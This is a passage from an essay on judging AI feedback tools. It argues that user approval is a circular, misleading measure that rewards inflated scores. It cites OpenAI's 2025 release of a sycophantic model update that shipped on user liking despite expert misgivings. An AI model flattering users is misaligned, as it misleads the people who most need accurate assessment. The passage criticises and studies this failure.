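The style that best resisted false claims was also the one users liked least. A developer choosing among the four styles by user satisfaction would reject it, and the writing results would give no reason to choose differently because they showed no difference in quality.

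Using approval as the true score would also be circular. A true score must be independent of the rating it checks, but users give their approval after reading that rating and partly because of it. Suppose a model gives essays random scores, and each user's approval is the sum of the essay's real merit and the score it received. If merit and the random scores have equal variance, the model's scores will correlate with approval at 0.71, even though they contain no information about the essays.

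Ranking models by user approval can also put a less accurate model above a more accurate one. If a user believes their essay deserves a 7 when it deserves a 3, a model that gives it a 7 will seem right to them, and a model that correctly gives it a 3 will seem four points too harsh. Approval is most misleading when it comes from the users who most overestimate their own work, and these users have the most to gain from an accurate assessment.

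User ratings can still show whether feedback feels respectful and whether people are likely to come back for more, which matters because accurate criticism doesn't help someone who stops reading it. OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows the risk of relying on ratings for more than that. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, it released a sycophantic update after tests suggested that the small number of users who tried it liked it, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.
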